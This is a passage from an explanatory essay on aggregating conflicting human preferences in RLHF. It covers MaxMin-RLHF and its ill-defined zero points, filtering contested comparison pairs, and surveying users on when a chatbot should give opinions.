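If the company must train a single policy for everyone, it can combine the camps' rewards explicitly instead of pooling their votes. It could maximise the average reward, or it could maximise the reward of whichever camp is worst off, as Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They take this idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences.

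Their method first groups the raters by assigning each one to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retraining each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeating until the groups stop changing. Each reinforcement learning step then finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group.

The case for protecting the worst-off group is that maximising the average can leave a minority much worse off. Suppose 90 per cent of users gain 0.5 from a change and 10 per cent lose 4. The average rises by 0.05, so a developer who maximises it will make the change. Maximising the average does protect a minority when its loss outweighs the majority's gain. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer an answer that the other 10 per cent find deeply offensive. The inoffensive answer has the higher average reward, even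 though the offensive one is chosen more often in the pooled data.

Shirali and colleagues argue that maximizing the score of the worst-off group is not a well-defined objective when the rewards are learned from comparisons. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes none of the choices that the scores predict, so the constant can't be estimated from any amount of comparison data. An objective should therefore rank answers the same way whatever the constants are. A weighted average of the groups' scores meets this requirement because each constant adds the same amount to every answer's average, but the minimum does not, because the constants affect which group has the lowest score.

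In the company's case, the choice of constant amounts to deciding what counts as zero for each camp:

| What counts as zero for both camps | Stands after worst-off training | Stands after average training |
|---|---|---|
| An answer without a stand | 3% | 20% |
| An answer with a stand | 65% | 20% |
| Halfway between the two | 50% | 20% |
| The reference model's mix of answers | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, every answer that takes a stand gives supporters +2 and opponents −2. Opponents always have the lower average, so training follows their preferences alone. In the second row, every answer without a stand gives supporters −2 and opponents +2, so training follows the supporters. The raters' choices are identical in all four rows.

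The proof also assumes that the objective combines the groups' scores for each answer separately, that the answers are varied enough for scores to take any value in some range, and that the combining rule is continuous or always rises with the scores. Chakraborty and colleagues use a slightly different objective, which averages each group's scores over the whole policy and then takes the minimum, but the table shows that the constants matter for it too.

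A defender of worst-off objectives can reply that some zero points are reasonable, the obvious one being what each group gets from the reference model. The objective then maximises the gain of whichever group gains least. This target is well defined, but if two camps want exactly opposite things, it leaves the policy at the reference model's 20 per cent, because a move in either direction would make one camp worse off.

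Averaging rewards requires assuming that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues also concede that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Worst-off training helps more when groups want different things that a single answer can combine. In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 80 per cent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. A policy trained on a single reward model wrote positive reviews and ignored length, while worst-off training produced reviews that were both positive and short.

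They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. In one dataset, ordinary training on an even mix of the groups won 56 per cent of comparisons with the untrained model for one group and 52 per cent for the other. Worst-off training raised these win rates to 57.5 and 60 per cent. In another dataset, it raised them from 55.9 and 52.6 per cent to 57.8 and 55.6 per cent. The test used only 50 prompts. If each prompt gave one independent comparison, a win rate would have a standard error of about 7 points, so most of these gains could be due to chance.

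Those groups were not fully opposed either. With an even mix, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. If the groups had always chosen opposite answers to the same pairs, the two figures would have added up to 100.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) got larger gains in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* by training a separate reward model for each group they found. Average accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They used 60 simulated raters, split equally among those who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and did not train a policy. Separate reward models preserve each group's preferences, but the developer still has to decide which one to use or how to combine them.

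All these methods need several choices from each rater. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves that, with one comparison per user, no algorithm can guarantee a given group more than a fixed fraction of the benefit it could have had. Collecting comparisons from more people doesn't raise that limit.

A developer can also apply the idea to collecting labels. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume that AI models label most comparisons by predicting what each person would choose, and ask whose real choices are most worth collecting. They score how accurately the labels represent each person, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At one setting, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. This scale has a natural zero, so the objection about constants doesn't apply.

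Using true labels for 20 per cent of comparisons closed 75 to 86 per cent of the gap between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true labels. The people in this experiment were again synthetic. With better labels, the company would understand both camps more accurately, but it would still have to decide which one to follow.

### Dropping contested pairs

Some developers may prefer to discard the pairs that raters disagree about. If raters are evenly split on whether a response should take a stand, and five randomly chosen raters judge each pair that differs only in this respect, all five will agree on about 6 per cent of the pairs. Half of those pairs will favour the stand, so training on them alone leaves its weight at zero.

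The filter is riskier when the split is slightly uneven, because it then amplifies the majority's preference, even though it is meant to remove controversy. If supporters make 60 per cent of the choices, answers that take a stand win by 4.6 to 1 in the pairs that remain. Filtering raises the learned weight from 0.31 to 1.53, and the policy would take a stand in 54 per cent of its answers instead of 25 per cent.

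Dropping pairs also removes the evenly split choices that help correct a leaning inherited from the base model. In the study by Ali and colleagues, a similar filter weakened training against toxicity.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless prove that discarding disagreement can be exactly right if the developer collects one choice from every type of rater on each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose two equal camps have weights of +4 and −1. Both choose the stand 26.4 per cent of the time and both reject it 1.3 per cent of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these two rates is 3, the sum of the weights, and half of that is their average. With more than three types, a broad class of methods that train the policy directly on choices must discard disagreements to find the best policy for the average reward.

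They tested this with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for reward models and from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for policies. To get unanimous labels, they redrew the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be impractical with people. For real data, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel every pair.

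If the company wants to keep this dispute out of its reward model, it should set aside all pairs that differ in taking a stand, whether or not raters disagreed on them. This would restore the full weight on correct facts, which the dispute had reduced. The company would then need another way to control when responses take a stand, such as a written rule.

### Asking about the principle

The company could instead ask a representative sample of its users when a chatbot should give its opinion on disputed questions, and let them choose "always", "only if asked", "never" or "I don't mind". With 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

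A developer could also ask people which answers they would accept. Suppose half of people prefer an answer that takes a stand and half prefer a balanced one, so the two tie when people have to choose. If 60 per cent of the first group would also accept a balanced answer and 30 per cent of the second would also accept a stand, balanced answers are acceptable to 80 per cent of people and stands to 65 per cent. Chua and colleagues found something similar in a small Malaysian study. The three answer positions were the most accepted on 57, 36 and 14 of the 107 prompts, respectively, but each had majority approval on between 73 and 80.

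Replies about principles also have weaknesses. People may endorse balance in general and still dislike a balanced answer about abortion. Whoever writes the question also influences the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the choice, revision and governance of such principles among the unsolved problems.

For this property, the company could combine several of the options by making balance the default, publishing the rule, and letting users turn opinions on without letting them pick a side. The survey would test whether people accept that default. If they split evenly over the principle too, the company should ask new users which setting they want instead of choosing a default for them.
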